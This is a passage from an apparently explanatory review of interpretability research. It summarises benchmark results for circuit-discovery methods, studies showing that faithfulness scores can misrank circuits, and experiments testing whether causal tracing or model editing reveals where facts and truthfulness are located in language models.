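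Both columns use the name-moving task, but the methods rank quite differently in each. Using averages instead of matched inputs as replacements raised the distance in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29, but found the known circuit slightly better. Even the information flow method, which compares vectors without changing any activations, found the known circuit far better than a random ranking.

The strangest result is for exact patching, which was the best of these methods on GPT-2 but here ranked the true connections below the others more often than not. *MIB* suggests that it did poorly because it measures each connection separately and because it is slow, so the team ran it on fewer examples. Neither reason clearly explains why it would do worse than random. The scores are also rough because there is only one known circuit. Random rankings should average 0.5, but the three that the team tried averaged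 0.44.

### Higher scores without a known answer

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores from a competition based on the benchmark. One team combined the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the data. On the name-moving task, the best entries only matched the baselines, with distances of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in a small Qwen model. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the second team's method did worse than basic attribution patching, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

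The gains were larger on the benchmark's other circuit measure, the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. A combination of four methods scored 2.43 for GPT-2's name-moving task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on inputs. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Such circuits may help identify useful components, but a circuit that outperforms the model isn't a more accurate account of it. None of the competition's entries has a score on the model with the known circuit, so we don't know whether they find true circuits more often.

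The benchmark's other track tests methods that look for a proposed algorithm's variables, and its correct answers aren't known either. Alignment search generally did best. Its interchange accuracy in the best layer was 91% to 100%, depending on the model, for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For the carry in two-digit addition, it was only 65% in Llama 3.1 and 35% in Gemma 2, which is about chance.

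A low score could mean that the method missed the carry or that the model doesn't store one, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. High scores are also ambiguous. The competition's gains in this track came partly from nonlinear transformations, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough nonlinear transformation can fit an algorithm to a network that doesn't use it.

### Can a score prefer the worse circuit?

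Circuit discovery also needs a score that distinguishes good circuits from bad ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in ordinary language models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the whole model's. They then measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which in nearly every task meant the same answer as the whole model. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

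They first made circuits by replacing parts of a known or published circuit, so no search method could have caused any errors. When they patched the excluded connections with values from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the language-model tasks. Most of these mistakes were small, with a median loss of one percentage point, or about three answers in 300, so some may be due only to the choice of prompts.

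The mistakes were much worse with zeros as replacements. On the task where GPT-2 continues a sentence with a later year, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of circuit pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 points less accurate. In one InterpBench model, it misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61.3 points.

Misranking also affected circuits found by search methods. On the four language-model tasks, with values taken from other prompts, it affected 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

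Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals caused the misrankings, because components inside a circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. They selected 100 clear misrankings and restored some of the original signals without changing either circuit. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per case, which made success more likely, but the same set also had to correct the ranking on new prompts.

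"Worse" in this study means worse at reproducing behaviour, not necessarily further from the true circuit. In one InterpBench model that Geng and colleagues tested, integrated gradients found 30 different circuits the same size as the known one, and they averaged 100% on the new prompts. At most one can be identical to the known circuit. Many of the differences may involve connections that carry nothing important, but a test of behaviour alone can't show which of the 30 is closest to the known circuit.

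Circuits that people found by hand are not a reliable standard either. The published circuit for GPT-2's name-moving task matched the model's answer 99% of the time, but the published circuit for completing Python documentation matched it only 34% of the time.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If an experiment has located a fact in a network, changing the network there should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

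The method for locating facts was causal tracing. The experimenter adds random noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at one token position. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. On average, tracing identified the early and middle MLP layers. ROME changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP layer's weights, and its designers used the tracing results to choose where to edit.

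Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across the nine layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

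These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer left much more of the variance unexplained, and tracing still accounted for at most an additional 3.2% of it. Tracing explained the most when the goal was to make the model answer the noisy prompt correctly, which is the situation most like tracing.

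Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where that information is during a normal run, which isn't necessarily where an edit would be most effective. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues later described are one way the two locations could differ.

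*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones initially seemed special, because adding a simple steering vector there made the model's answers more truthful and informative than adding one at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

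The difference mostly disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as training the whole model, but edits at 16 random heads often did too. When they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were just as effective alone.

A trained edit can add behaviour that a head never produced before, so this experiment doesn't rule out that the selected heads were involved in truthfulness. They kept a slight advantage over the random heads when the model had to choose among fixed answers. But the comparison with random heads was needed to show that the success of an edit at the selected heads was no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

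### What separates the successes from the failures?

In the successful tests, the experiment measured nearly the same thing that the claim described. Shiu and colleagues used a simulation to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, then checked by activating those neurons. ACDC searches for connections that affect the output when an experimenter swaps activations, and Gupta and colleagues had trained their models so that only swaps inside the circuit would affect it. Each test also involved one well-defined behaviour.

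The failures often began with a correct result. Certain faults stop Donkey Kong from starting, and restoring a few layers brings back "Seattle". Researchers went wrong when they
used these results to name a transistor's function and to choose a layer to edit, which the experiments hadn't tested. Simple comparisons, such as running another program on the chip or editing at random heads, would often have exposed the problem. A faithfulness score can mislead in a similar way, because it measures how a circuit behaves when the rest of the network has been changed, but researchers use it to judge how the circuit behaves in the unchanged network.

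Exact patching doesn't fit this pattern. It scored only 0.28, even though it measures each connection's effect directly and the network was trained so that these effects would reveal the circuit. Tests on many more networks with known circuits could show whether the low score came from a peculiarity of this model or from a weakness in testing connections one at a time.
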